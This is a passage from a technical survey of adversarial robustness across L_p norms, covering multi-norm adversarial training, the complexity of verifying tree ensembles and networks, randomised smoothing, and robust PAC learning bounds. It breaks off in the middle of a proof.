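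The argument assumes that all the evidence comes from features that at least one attacker can reverse. If there were a further feature that neither could change, a classifier could rely on it against both. The budgets must also be large enough, here 2η for L_∞ and 2 for L_1. If the L_1 budget were 0.9, the L_1 attacker couldn't change the sign of x_0, and the classifier that uses only this feature would be 95% accurate against both attackers. The proof also uses the constant-label definition of an error.

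Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real data are much more complicated, and their experiments show a milder conflict. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 for L_∞ and about 7.8 for L_1, networks trained against a single attacker had robust accuracies against that attacker of 71.0% for L_∞ and 66.2% for L_1. One network trained against both had 65.7% and 62.5%, with a union accuracy of 61.1%. Without a trade-off, union accuracy could have reached 66.2%.

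### Training against the union

If an attacker can choose any of the three balls, A(x) is their union, so accuracy against the union can't exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy.

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train against such an attacker. Both run a separate attack for each norm on every training image. The "max" method trains on whichever manipulation gives the highest loss, and the "avg" method trains on all of them.

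Maini and colleagues argued that separate attacks for each norm search the union of the balls poorly, because each attack ignores the perturbations in the other balls. At each step, their attack, multi steepest descent (MSD), calculates the gradient once, tries an L_1, an L_2 and an L_∞ step from the current point, and projects each result onto the ball for that norm. It continues from the projected point with the highest loss, so the search can move from one ball to another.

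The CIFAR-10 networks were trained with budgets of 12 for L_1, 0.5 for L_2 and 0.03 for L_∞. MSD reached a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for avg and 34.9% for max. The MSD network's accuracy was 81.1% without an attack, 53.0% under L_1 attacks, 64.3% under L_2 attacks and 48.0% under L_∞ attacks. On MNIST, union accuracy was 58.4% for MSD, 42.1% for max and 34.9% for avg.

MSD's advantage may depend on the details of training. In a later comparison by Croce and Hein, max and MSD performed almost equally, at 44.0% and 43.9%. Maini and colleagues found that max was very sensitive to its training settings. On MNIST, only 10% of the settings they tried gave it a union accuracy above 40%.

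### Filling the gap between the L_1 and L_∞ balls

Robustness to L_1 and L_∞ attackers also gives some protection against attackers in the norms between them, but the union of the two balls alone guarantees little. For budgets of 12 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the largest L_2 ball inside the union has a radius of only about 0.22. An attacker can leave both balls by changing one value by just over 8/255 and each of the others by about 1/255.

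The guarantee is much stronger for a linear classifier. The instances on one side of its boundary form a convex set, so if both balls lie on the correct side, the convex hull of their union does too. This hull contains every point on a line segment joining the two balls.

The dual norms show how large an L_2 ball this covers. Let the score be a distance m from the threshold, with weights w. Robustness to an L_1 budget k_1 requires k_1‖w‖_∞ < m, and robustness to an L_∞ budget k_∞ requires k_∞‖w‖_1 < m. Since the sum of the squared weights is at most the largest weight (in absolute value) times the sum of all the absolute weights,

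‖w‖_2² ≤ ‖w‖_∞ · ‖w‖_1 < m² / (k_1 k_∞).

The smallest successful L_2 perturbation has size m/‖w‖_2, which is therefore greater than √(k_1 k_∞), regardless of the number of features. For k_1 = 12 and k_∞ = 8/255, this bound is about 0.61, more than the usual L_2 budget of 0.5.

Croce and Hein proved an exact formula for every p between 1 and ∞. With r = k_1/k_∞, α the fractional part of r, and 1/p + 1/q = 1, the largest L_p ball in the hull has radius

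k_1 / (r − α + α^q)^(1/q).

They applied it to networks built from ReLUs, simple units that output 0 for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear within a region around each input, so the formula holds as far as the region extends. Their training method pushes both the edges of the region and the boundary between classes away from each training image, in L_1 and L_∞ distance. Verification programs then checked the L_1, L_2 and L_∞ balls:

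| Images | Budgets for L_1, L_2, L_∞ | No attack | Proved union accuracy | Union accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 97.0% | 79.2% | 87.6% |
| Traffic signs | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | 84.0% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 53.0% | 35.4% | 36.2% |

True union accuracy on the tested images lies between the last two columns. The budgets are small, and accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images is low. A network adversarially trained against all three norms had higher accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, 42.9%, but the programs couldn't prove it robust on any image.

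Croce and Hein later used the same geometry to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training, though without proofs. Their method, E-AT, leaves out L_2 attacks and runs either an L_1 or an L_∞ attack on each batch of images, favoring the one that currently causes more errors. It takes about as much compute as training against one norm, while MSD takes about twice as much and max about three times as much. The table uses the same network design and budgets as the single-norm comparison above.

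| Method | No attack | L_1 | L_2 | L_∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 80.4% | 48.6% | 66.0% | 45.7% | 44.0% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 52.1% | 68.4% | 40.8% | 40.1% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 49.5% | 65.9% | 44.9% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 53.0% | 66.4% | 43.0% | 42.4% |

E-AT reaches 66.4% under L_2 without training on L_2 attacks. Resisting all three attackers reduces robustness mainly under L_1, where training against L_1 alone gave 59.5%.

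Two experiments suggest that the hull argument roughly holds for these networks. Croce and Hein varied the L_1 and L_∞ budgets used in training while keeping their product the same. Robustness under L_2 hardly changed, as the hull formula predicts, even though the radius of the largest L_2 ball inside the union varied from 0.13 to 0.44. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who uses a fraction λ of the L_1 budget and 1 − λ of the L_∞ budget on the same image, which allows exactly the perturbations in the hull. This lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Combining L_∞ changes with small rotations and shifts lowered another network's accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0%.

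E-AT can also fine-tune a network that is already trained. Three passes through the training data raised the union accuracy of a very large L_∞-trained CIFAR-10 network from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its L_∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, with budgets of 255, 2 and 4/255 for L_1, L_2 and L_∞, one pass raised a transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered its accuracy without an attack from 72.8% to 68.0%.

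Further training against only one norm can weaken earlier protection. When Croce and Hein trained the same large CIFAR-10 network further against L_1 alone, its L_1 accuracy rose to 70.2% but its L_∞ accuracy fell to 33.9%. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) did similar experiments with many kinds of attack and found that brief training on a pixel attack even reduced robustness to that attack.

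### Recent multi-norm methods

*S2O* (2026) extends *RAMP* (2024), Jiang and Singh's multi-norm training method, with a method based on the statistics of a network's weights. It claims the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 for two sets of budgets. The L_1, L_2 and L_∞ budgets are 12, 0.5 and 2/255 in the first set, and 12, 1.5 and 8/255 in the second. The hull formula gives L_2 radii of about 0.31 and 0.61 for these sets, below the L_2 budgets, so even a linear classifier that resists the L_1 and L_∞ attackers could fail against the L_2 attacker.

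*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses a network with several specialised parts, called experts, and selects among them for each input. Its union accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 18.23%, compared with 15.21% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, its union accuracy was 39.65%, compared with 35.84% for MSD. Its ImageNet-100 accuracy without an attack was 73.58%.

Papers define "union" accuracy differently. *Generalist++* (2025) defines it as the average of L_2 and L_∞ accuracy. By that measure, the small L_∞-trained network in the first CIFAR-10 comparison would score 53.9%, although it resists all three attackers on only 6.3% of images.

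## How does the choice of p change the work of proving that no attack exists?

Most of the robust accuracies in the previous sections are only upper bounds because they come from attack programs. Verification tries to prove that no manipulation in A(x) causes an error. A verification method is sound if its proofs are always right, and complete if it finds a proof whenever one exists. A sound but incomplete method leaves some robust instances unproved, so it gives a lower bound on robust accuracy.

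Decision trees show the effect of p most clearly. A tree's prediction changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so a program needs to check only finitely many cases, even if the ball contains infinitely many points.

### One decision tree

At each step, a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold, and it ends at a leaf that holds the prediction. The instances that reach a given leaf form a box, with a separate range for each feature. Suppose a spam filter uses two features and has four leaves:

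| Box | Prediction |
|---|---|
| x_1 ≤ 8 and x_2 ≤ 9 | spam |
| x_1 ≤ 8 and x_2 > 9 | legitimate |
| x_1 > 8 and x_2 ≤ 3 | legitimate |
| x_1 > 8 and x_2 > 3 | spam |

The email x = (5, 5) is spam, and the filter blocks it. An attacker has to reach one of the two boxes labeled legitimate. The smallest change that reaches a box moves each feature that is out of range to the nearest end of its range and leaves the other features alone. This change is the smallest for every p, and only its measured size depends on p. (The next table ignores the tiny extra amount needed to get past a threshold.)

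| Wrong box | Smallest change | L_0 | L_1 | L_2 | L_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 ≤ 8 and x_2 > 9 | (0, 4) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| x_1 > 8 and x_2 ≤ 3 | (3, −2) | 2 | 5 | 3.61 | 3 |

If the attacker has a budget of 3.8, the filter is robust at x against the L_1 attacker, who needs 4, but not against the L_2 or L_∞ attacker. An L_0 attacker needs to change only one feature.

The choice of p hardly affects the work for a single tree, which Wang and colleagues verify this way for any p. Computing the distance to one box takes time proportional to the number of features d, so a tree with n leaves takes O(nd) time. Calzavara and colleagues removed the factor d. Each step down the tree narrows the range of only one feature, so a program can update the distance instead of recalculating it. For p = 2, going to x_1 > 8 adds 3² = 9 to the squared distance, and then going to x_2 ≤ 3 adds 2² = 4, which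 gives a distance of √13 ≈ 3.61.

### Sums of stumps

Practical classifiers usually combine many trees. The simplest combination uses stumps, which are trees that make only one comparison. Each stump outputs one of two numbers, and the sign of their sum decides the class. Since a stump looks at a single feature, the sum splits into one part per feature:

F(x) = g_1(x_1) + … + g_d(x_d).

Each g_j is a staircase that jumps at the thresholds for feature j.

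For example, suppose a filter uses three features, all equal to 0 in the original email. The email scores 12, and the filter blocks it as long as the score is above 0. Each feature has one threshold, and the score drops when the feature reaches it.

| Feature | Threshold | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |

The attacker needs a total drop of at least 12.

For p = ∞, a program can treat the features separately. It finds the lowest value of each g_j between x_j − k and x_j + k and adds these values. With k = 5, the attacker can reach the thresholds of features 2 and 3 and lower the score by 14, so the attack succeeds.

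For p = 0, the program sorts the features by their largest possible drop in score and adds up the k largest drops, as in the attack on a linear score. The total is 9 when k = 1, so the filter still blocks the email, but it rises to 16 when k = 2 and the email gets through. Sorting takes O(d log d) time, which is slightly more than proportional to d.

For p = 1, the features share one budget. Suppose k = 10. Feature 1 offers the largest drop in score and also the largest drop per unit of budget, 1.5 compared with 1.4. If a program chooses it first, the remaining 4 units aren't enough to reach another threshold, so the total drop is 9. Changing features 2 and 3 instead uses all 10 units and lowers the score by 14. The program would miss this attack and wrongly report the email as safe. It could instead try every combination of features. There are only eight combinations here, but with 50 features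 there are more than 10^15.

### The knapsack reduction

Wang and colleagues proved that for stumps and any p strictly between 0 and ∞, deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete. A proposed attack can be checked quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But a method that quickly decided whether an attack exists could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

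The proof starts from the knapsack problem, a classic NP-complete problem. There are T items with weights w_i and values v_i, and the question is whether some of them have a total weight of at most C and a total value of at least D. Wang and colleagues turn any such problem into a question about stumps:

1. Each item gets its own feature and its own stump.
2. The threshold of stump i lies w_i^(1/p) above x_i. Reaching it adds w_i to the sum |δ_1|^p + … + |δ_d|^p.
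3. The score starts at D and drops by v_i when feature i reaches its threshold. The prediction changes when the score is 0 or less.
4. The attacker's budget is k = C^(1/p), so the sum in step 2 may be at most C.

Choosing which thresholds to reach now amounts to choosing items. The chosen items must weigh no more than C to keep the perturbation within the budget, and they must be worth at least D to change the prediction. An attack exists exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution, so a fast, complete verifier for stumps would solve every knapsack problem.

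The three-feature filter with p = 1 and k = 10 corresponds to a knapsack with weights 6, 5 and 5, values 9, 7 and 7, C = 10 and D = 12. If p = 2 and the thresholds stay the same, the weights become 36, 25 and 25. A budget of √50 ≈ 7.07 then allows features 2 and 3 together, but not feature 1 with either of them.

Verifying stumps against L_1 and L_2 attackers is hard because budget that doesn't take a feature to its next threshold is wasted, so the attacker has to find a combination of changes that uses the shared budget well. A shared budget alone doesn't make verification hard. Any amount of budget is useful against a linear score, and simple formulas give the best L_1 and L_2 perturbations. With stumps, the problem of finding a good combination doesn't arise for p = ∞, because changing one feature leaves the limits on the others as they were. For p = 0, every changed feature uses the same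 amount of budget, so the largest drops are always the best choice.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and knapsack problems are easy when the weights are small whole numbers. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the budget into small steps and fill in a table. The table gives the lowest score an attacker could reach with each amount of budget by changing only the first feature, then the first two, and so on. The program rounds costs in the attacker's favour, so the method is sound but incomplete. In the example with p = 1, rounding costs down to even numbers would turn 6, 5 and 5 into 6, 4 and 4. Changing features 1 and 2 would then appear to fit within the budget, for a drop of 16. If the email had a starting score of 15, it would be safe, because the largest real drop is 14, but the program couldn't prove it.

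With fine steps, the rounding has little effect. Wang and colleagues tested their method against L_1 attackers on five data sets, with 20 stumps per classifier. The error rates it guaranteed under attack were within 0.1 percentage points of the exact ones, and it ran 40 to 120 times faster than an exact solver. But the exact solver took about a tenth of a second or less per instance, so classifiers this small are easy to verify exactly in practice.

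The exact method for p = 0 showed that some of these classifiers, all trained against L_∞ attackers, were seriously vulnerable to a change in a single feature. For a classifier that tells handwritten 2s from 6s, changing one pixel was enough to cause an error on 26.4% of test images, including those it already got wrong. On a diabetes data set, changing one feature was enough to cause an error on 100% of test examples.

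### Ensembles of deeper trees

Deeper trees make exact verification hard even for p = ∞. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether a sum of trees gives any input, however far away, a positive score.

The proof uses 3-SAT, another NP-complete problem. Given a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true". Each of the m clauses becomes a tree that checks its three variables and outputs 1 if the clause is true and −m if it is false. The outputs add up to m if every clause is true, and to at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if any clause is false. A positive score is therefore possible exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. An attacker with a large enough budget can try every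 combination under any norm, so no choice of p makes the general problem easy.

Stumps can't represent clauses in this way, because the effect of one feature on their sum never depends on the value of another.

The choice of p still affects how verification programs work. An L_∞ ball is a box, and if every two boxes in a collection overlap, they all share a point. A program can therefore find out which leaves an L_∞ attacker can reach together by checking them in pairs. This doesn't work for other norms. Suppose x = (0, 0), k = 1, one tree has a leaf for x_1 ≥ 0.6, and another has a leaf for x_2 ≥ 0.6. An L_1 attacker can reach either leaf, and the two boxes overlap, but reaching both leaves together requires moving an L_1 distance of 1.2. For norms other than L_∞, Wang and colleagues therefore also compute the region where the boxes overlap and measure its distance from x. Their incomplete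 method for L_1 gave the exact error rate on four of five data sets and 8.8% instead of 8.6% on the fifth.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* also describes an exact method for p = 0, 1, 2 and ∞. It expresses the trees as linear constraints on variables, some of which must be 0 or 1, and uses a general-purpose solver to find the smallest successful perturbation. Solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble, so testers often set a time limit.

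*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster way to search for L_∞ attacks. Successful attacks on the same ensemble tend to change the same few features, so the program searches those first. This made the search 7.7 times faster on average, but it helps only when an attack exists. If the restricted search finds nothing, an attack that changes other features may still work, so a proof of robustness requires the full search.

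### Trees with thresholds far apart

Calzavara and colleagues instead trained tree ensembles that are easy to verify, in which each tree votes for a class and the majority wins. Their earlier example, which has thresholds of 10, 12 and 17 on the same feature, shows why ordinary ensembles are hard to verify. With x_1 = 11 and k = 2, a verifier that checked each tree separately would find that the attacker can fool two of the three trees, even though no single value of x_1 fools both.

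The large-spread condition excludes such cases by requiring thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than 2k apart. An attacker can only cross thresholds within k of the original value, and two such thresholds are at most 2k apart. Here 2k = 4, so the thresholds 10 and 12 violate the condition, while 12 and 17 satisfy it. If x_1 = 14, the attacker can cross 12 but not 17, and if x_1 = 16, it can cross 17 but not 12. If x_1 = 15, it can cross neither.

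In a large-spread ensemble, changing a feature can therefore help against at most one tree, and attacks on different trees never interfere. For each tree, the verifier finds the smallest perturbation that fools it. It then combines these perturbations, from smallest to largest, until they fool a majority of the trees, and checks whether the result fits the budget. For p = 0 the sizes add up, for p = ∞ only the largest size matters, and for other values of p the p-th powers of the sizes add up.

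Suppose an attacker needs to fool three of five trees, and each tree can be fooled by changing one feature, by 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. The attacker needs a budget of 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 4.5 for p = 1, √(1 + 2.25 + 4) ≈ 2.69 for p = 2, and 2 for p = ∞. With m trees and N total nodes, the check takes O(N + m log m) time, where the m log m term is for sorting.

Ordinary training doesn't produce such ensembles. In preliminary experiments, any two trees from the same random forest violated the condition. The training algorithm therefore picks trees with few conflicts and moves the conflicting thresholds apart, which can make the trees less accurate. The next table gives the results for 101 trees against the largest L_∞ budget tested on each data set. A range means that the verifier for ordinary forests ran out of time on some instances.

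| Data set | k | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2s and 6s | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two kinds of clothing | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| REWEMA, malware | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The two image data sets benefited most. On Webspam, the condition lowered accuracy by nine points and raised robust accuracy by only one, so its main benefit there was easier verification. With 25 smaller trees, the condition lowered accuracy by at most two points on every data set.

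Verification is much faster. Checking all the MNIST test images took 129 seconds, whereas SILVA, Ranzato and Zanella's verifier for ordinary tree ensembles, took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest with the same number of trees. SILVA also failed to decide 190 images within its limits of 60 seconds and 64 GB of memory.

### What the condition demands for different p

The difference between two thresholds is a single number, so its size is the same under every norm from p = 1 upwards. For a given k, the large-spread condition is therefore identical for L_1, L_2 and L_∞, but the customary budgets are very different. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so two useful thresholds can't be more than 1 apart. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.5 for L_2 or 12 for L_1, no two trees could use the same colour value. The budgets in the table are much smaller.

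For p = 0, trees can't share features at any budget k of at least 1, because the L_0 size of a single number is 0 or 1, which is never more than 2k. This restriction is unavoidable, since an L_0 attacker who changes a feature can move it past all its thresholds. If 101 trees had to split the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, each would get fewer than eight on average.

### Boosted trees

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to boosting, which trains trees one after another so that each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Each tree outputs a number, and the sum determines the class, as with stumps.

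An L_∞ attacker against a large-spread boosted ensemble picks the most damaging reachable leaf in each tree, so verification takes time proportional to the number of nodes. For p = 1 and p = 2, verifying large-spread ensembles is NP-hard. The knapsack construction implies this because each of its stumps uses a different feature, which makes the ensemble large-spread.

Majority voting avoids the difficulty because fooling any tree gains the attacker exactly one vote. The table compares how much perturbation the attacker uses and what the attacker gains in each case.

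| Ensemble and attacker | Cost of each change | Gain from each change | Exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps, p = 0 | always 1 | varies | take the largest gains |
| Large-spread majority vote, any p | varies | always one vote | take the smallest costs |
| Large-spread boosted trees, p = ∞ | no shared budget | varies | take the best leaf in every tree |
| Large-spread boosted trees, p = 0 | a small whole number | varies | fill in a table |
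| Large-spread boosted trees, p = 1 or 2 | varies | varies | no fast method known |

Calzavara and colleagues claim that the case p = 0 is NP-hard too, but their proof has a gap. The proof turns each integer s in another hard problem into a tree that uses s features. A 30-digit integer would need at least 10^29 features, so the reduction doesn't run in polynomial time. Their own algorithm also contradicts the claim, unless P = NP. The algorithm fills in a table with a row for each tree and a column for each number of changed features up to k. Changing features that no tree uses has no effect, so the table needs at most one more column than the ensemble has nodes, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

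For p = 1 and 2, the program also multiplies the costs by a power of 10 to make them whole numbers, then fills in a table. The table can become very large. Rounding keeps it small, and the proofs remain sound if the rounding favours the attacker.

The large-spread condition reduces accuracy less in boosted ensembles. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Webspam, accuracy did not fall for L_∞ and fell by at most three points for L_0 and L_1. Against an L_0 attacker who may change three pixels, the large-spread MNIST ensemble had a robust accuracy of 96%. For an ordinary boosted ensemble, an exact solver with ten seconds per image could only narrow this figure to between 23% and 65%. The condition doesn't always improve robustness. On Fashion-MNIST with an L_1 budget of 0.15, robust accuracy was 66% with the condition and 72% without it.

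The gain in speed also varied. Verification took 2 seconds for 500 Webspam instances and L_0 attackers, compared with 902 seconds for an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On MNIST with the smallest L_∞ budget, SILVA was faster, taking 1 second compared with 13.

### Neural networks

Exact verification is also hard for neural networks. According to Wang and colleagues, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete for networks of ReLUs, the units that replace negative inputs with 0.

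A small construction with 3-SAT shows that changing p doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the features run from 0 to 1, and the attacker starts with all of them at 0.5 and has an L_∞ budget of 0.5. The clause "a or not b or c" becomes the expression

1 − ReLU(b − a − c).

When the features are 0 or 1, the value computed for a clause is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, and it is never above 1. To rule out feature values in between, the network subtracts a penalty of x_i − ReLU(2x_i − 1) for every feature. The penalty is 0 when x_i is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

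The total score can therefore reach the number of clauses only if all features are 0 or 1 and every clause is true. If the network changes its prediction at that score, an attack exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. The attacker can reach all the same inputs with a budget of d for L_0, d/2 for L_1 or √d/2 for L_2.

Many verification methods for networks are therefore incomplete. A simple one calculates a range for the output of each unit. In the first layer, a unit's input is a linear score, so the dual-norm formula gives a bound on how far it can rise or fall.

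From the second layer on, the method treats the ranges as independent, as if the attacker could choose each unit's output separately. This can make the bounds too wide. Suppose two units both output the same feature, which lies between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but their separate ranges allow anything from −1 to 1.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and independent for each feature. The proof doesn't require analysing the network's internal calculations, but it applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the ordinary classifier inside it.

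Suppose the most common class has a probability of at least q under the noise, and q is above 1/2. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer to every input whose L_2 distance from x is less than

σΦ⁻¹(q).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a standard normal variable is below 2.33 99% of the time.

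The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with q. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ of L_2 size r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Before the move, at least a share q of the cloud lies in the region where the ordinary classifier gives the top class. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the region that loses most from the move has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This boundary is σΦ⁻¹(q) away from x, in the direction of δ. After the move, the centre of the cloud is closer to it by r, and the region's share of the cloud is

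Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ).

This is above 1/2 as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(q). The noise spreads equally in all directions, so the direction of δ doesn't matter and the method naturally gives an L_2 guarantee.

With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16, more than twice the usual L_2 budget for CIFAR-10. The inclusions between balls turn this into weaker guarantees for the other norms. With d = 3,072, the L_∞ guarantee is 1.16/√3,072, or about 5.4/255, which is below the usual 8/255. The L_1 guarantee is 1.16, compared with a usual budget of 12. For L_0, the proof covers any change to one colour value but not every change to two, since changing two values from 0 to 1 has an L_2 size of 1.41.

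The L_∞ guarantee gets worse as images get larger. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values, so the same L_2 radius guarantees an L_∞ radius of only about 0.8/255. Covering the usual budget of 4/255 would take an L_2 radius of about 6.1, more than 12 times σ. A larger σ increases the radius for a given q, but σ = 0.5 is already half the brightness range, and more noise makes the image harder to recognise, which tends to lower q.

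A program has to estimate q by counting answers, which limits the radius it can prove. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, q is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises only to about 1.9. That is just enough to cover an L_∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which requires an L_2 radius of 1.74. Such a proof is also slightly weaker than one for a decision tree, because there is up to a 0.1% chance that the estimate of q is too high.

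Other kinds of randomness suit other norms. For L_0, the method can hide most of the image instead of adding noise. Suppose each copy of an MNIST image shows the classifier only 45 of the 784 pixels, chosen at random. An attacker who changes 11 pixels can affect only the copies that show at least one of them, or about 48%. If the classifier assigned 99% of the copies to one class before the attack, it still assigns at least 51% to that class, so the most common answer stays the same whichever 11 pixels the attacker changes and however large the changes are.

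## How much more data does robust learning need when the attacker's set can be anything?

Verification starts from a trained classifier, while learning theory is used to study how many labeled examples a developer needs to train one that will be robust on most new instances.

The theory assumes that the training examples and all future instances come independently from the same unknown distribution. The developer picks a family of candidate classifiers, called a hypothesis class. A simple example is the class of filters that block emails with at least t links, with one filter for each threshold t.

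The VC dimension of a family, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of instances that its members can label in every possible way. The threshold filters can label a single email with five links either way, since t = 3 blocks it and t = 8 lets it through. They can't do this for two emails with three and seven links, because no threshold blocks the first and lets the second through, so the family has VC dimension 1. Filters that block emails whose link count falls within some range, such as 4 to 9, have VC dimension 2.

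Theorists write d for the VC dimension, which is not the number of features. Suppose some member of the family never makes a mistake, which they call the realisable case. The best learning algorithms then need a number of examples proportional to

(d + log(1/δ))/ε

to reach an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and for some distributions no algorithm can manage with many fewer. This is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". Here ε is the permitted error rate, not the attacker's budget, although image papers use the same letter for the budget. Halving the permitted error rate roughly doubles the number of examples.

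Robust PAC learning requires the same guarantee for the robust error, the probability that a new instance x has some manipulation in A(x) that the classifier misclassifies. The natural method is robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), which picks the classifier in the family that is robust on the most training examples. Suppose the training data are a legitimate email with three links and a spam email with nine, and the attacker can add or remove up to two links. The legitimate email can then have as many as five links and the spam email as few as seven, so RERM picks a threshold of 6 or 7. Adversarial training is a practical approximation of RERM.

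RERM is a proper learner, so it always returns a member of the family. An improper learner may return something else, such as a majority vote. If three filters block link counts of 0–10, 0–2 and 8–10, their majority vote blocks 0–2 and 8–10, which no filter with a single range can do.

### A simple family that defeats every proper learner

In ordinary learning, a proper learner that minimises errors on the training data does nearly as well as any other method. For robust learning, however, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a family with VC dimension 1 and an attacker for which every proper learner fails, even with unlimited data.

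A small version of their construction uses six legitimate emails that have no manipulations in common. Each filter in the family lets through all six unaltered emails, but for each of two of them, it wrongly blocks one altered version. There is one filter for each of the 15 pairs of emails, and no two filters block the same altered version.

This family has VC dimension 1. To label two altered emails in every possible way, one filter would have to block both and another only the first. That is impossible because at most one filter blocks any given altered email.

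Now suppose that only four of the six emails ever occur, all equally often, and the learner doesn't know which four. One filter in the family is robust at all four, because its two weak spots are at the emails that never occur. Two training examples reveal at most two of the four. A proper learner has to choose a filter with two weak spots, but it can choose one whose weak spots are both at emails it hasn't seen. If the two examples are different emails, two of the four unseen emails also occur. If those two were chosen at random, an average of one weak spot falls on an email that occurs, so the average robust error is 1/4. The average error is higher if both examples are the same email.

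With 3m emails, m weak spots per filter and m training examples, the average robust error is still at least 1/4. Montasser and colleagues combined these families for all values of m into one family that still has VC dimension 1. For any proper learner and any number of training examples, there is a distribution on which the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some filter in the family has a robust error of 0.

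The attacker in this proof uses ordinary distance balls, so assuming an L_p attacker doesn't avoid the problem. But the family is artificial, and Montasser and colleagues left open whether common neural network designs behave this way.

An improper learner can easily solve the six-email example by taking a majority vote of any three different filters. No two of them block the same altered email, so the majority lets everything through and is robust at all six emails. The attacker can fool each filter but not most of them at once, as with the three decision trees whose errors lay at different values of a feature.

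### From an exponential bound to the ordinary one

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every family with a finite VC dimension, whatever the attacker's sets look like. Their algorithm runs RERM on many small subsets of the training data and combines the resulting classifiers by boosting. Each round gives more weight to the manipulations that the earlier classifiers get wrong, and the rounds continue until the majority vote is correct on every manipulation of every training example. The final vote can be reconstructed from a small number of training examples, and a classifier with such a short description is unlikely to fit a large data set by luck.

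The number of examples in their bound grows roughly as d·d*, where d* is the dual VC dimension. The dual reverses the roles of instances and classifiers, so d* is the largest number of classifiers in the family for which the instances produce every possible pattern of answers. For linear classifiers d* is about as large as d, but for some families it is 2^(d+1) − 1. For such a family with d = 10, d* is 2,047 and d·d* is about 20,000.

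They asked whether a bound proportional to d was possible. Hanneke and Shaeiri answered this in a preprint of September 2026. In the realisable case,

O((d + log(1/δ))/ε)

examples are enough for every known attacker, where O hides a constant factor. This is the same rate as for ordinary learning. No algorithm can improve on it for all attackers, since an attacker who can't change anything is one of the cases it covers. If no member of the family is perfectly robust, O((d + log(1/δ))/ε²) examples bring the robust error to within ε of the best member's, which also matches ordinary learning.

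A large budget therefore doesn't raise the worst-case amount of data needed, but even the best classifier in the class may do poorly, as it does against an L_∞ attacker who can turn every image into the same grey. The theorem only guarantees an error close to that of the best classifier in the class.

### Binomial bagging

Hanneke and Shaeiri's algorithm runs RERM on every subset of the m training examples and combines the resulting 2^m classifiers by vote. The name "binomial bagging" comes from an equivalent description in which a coin toss decides whether to keep each example. Bagging, introduced by Breiman in 1996, trains classifiers on random samples of the data and combines their answers.

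To prove the realisable case, Hanneke and Shaeiri remove one training example i, run binomial bagging on the others, and check whether the vote is robust at x_i. Let q be the number of examples for which this test fails. For each failure, they fix one manipulation z_i in A(x_i) that the vote gets wrong. They then count subsets in two ways to show that q is at most 60d, regardless of m.

**The average classifier makes many errors.** Half of all 2^m subsets omit example i. The vote among the classifiers from these subsets is wrong at z_i, so at least half of those classifiers are wrong there. So at least a quarter of all subsets give a classifier that errs at z_i. This holds for each of the q failures, so the average classifier errs on at least q/4 of the fixed manipulations.

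It follows that at least 1/16 of the subsets give classifiers with q/5 or more errors. If fewer did, the average would be below

(1/16)·q + (15/16)·(q/5) = q/4.

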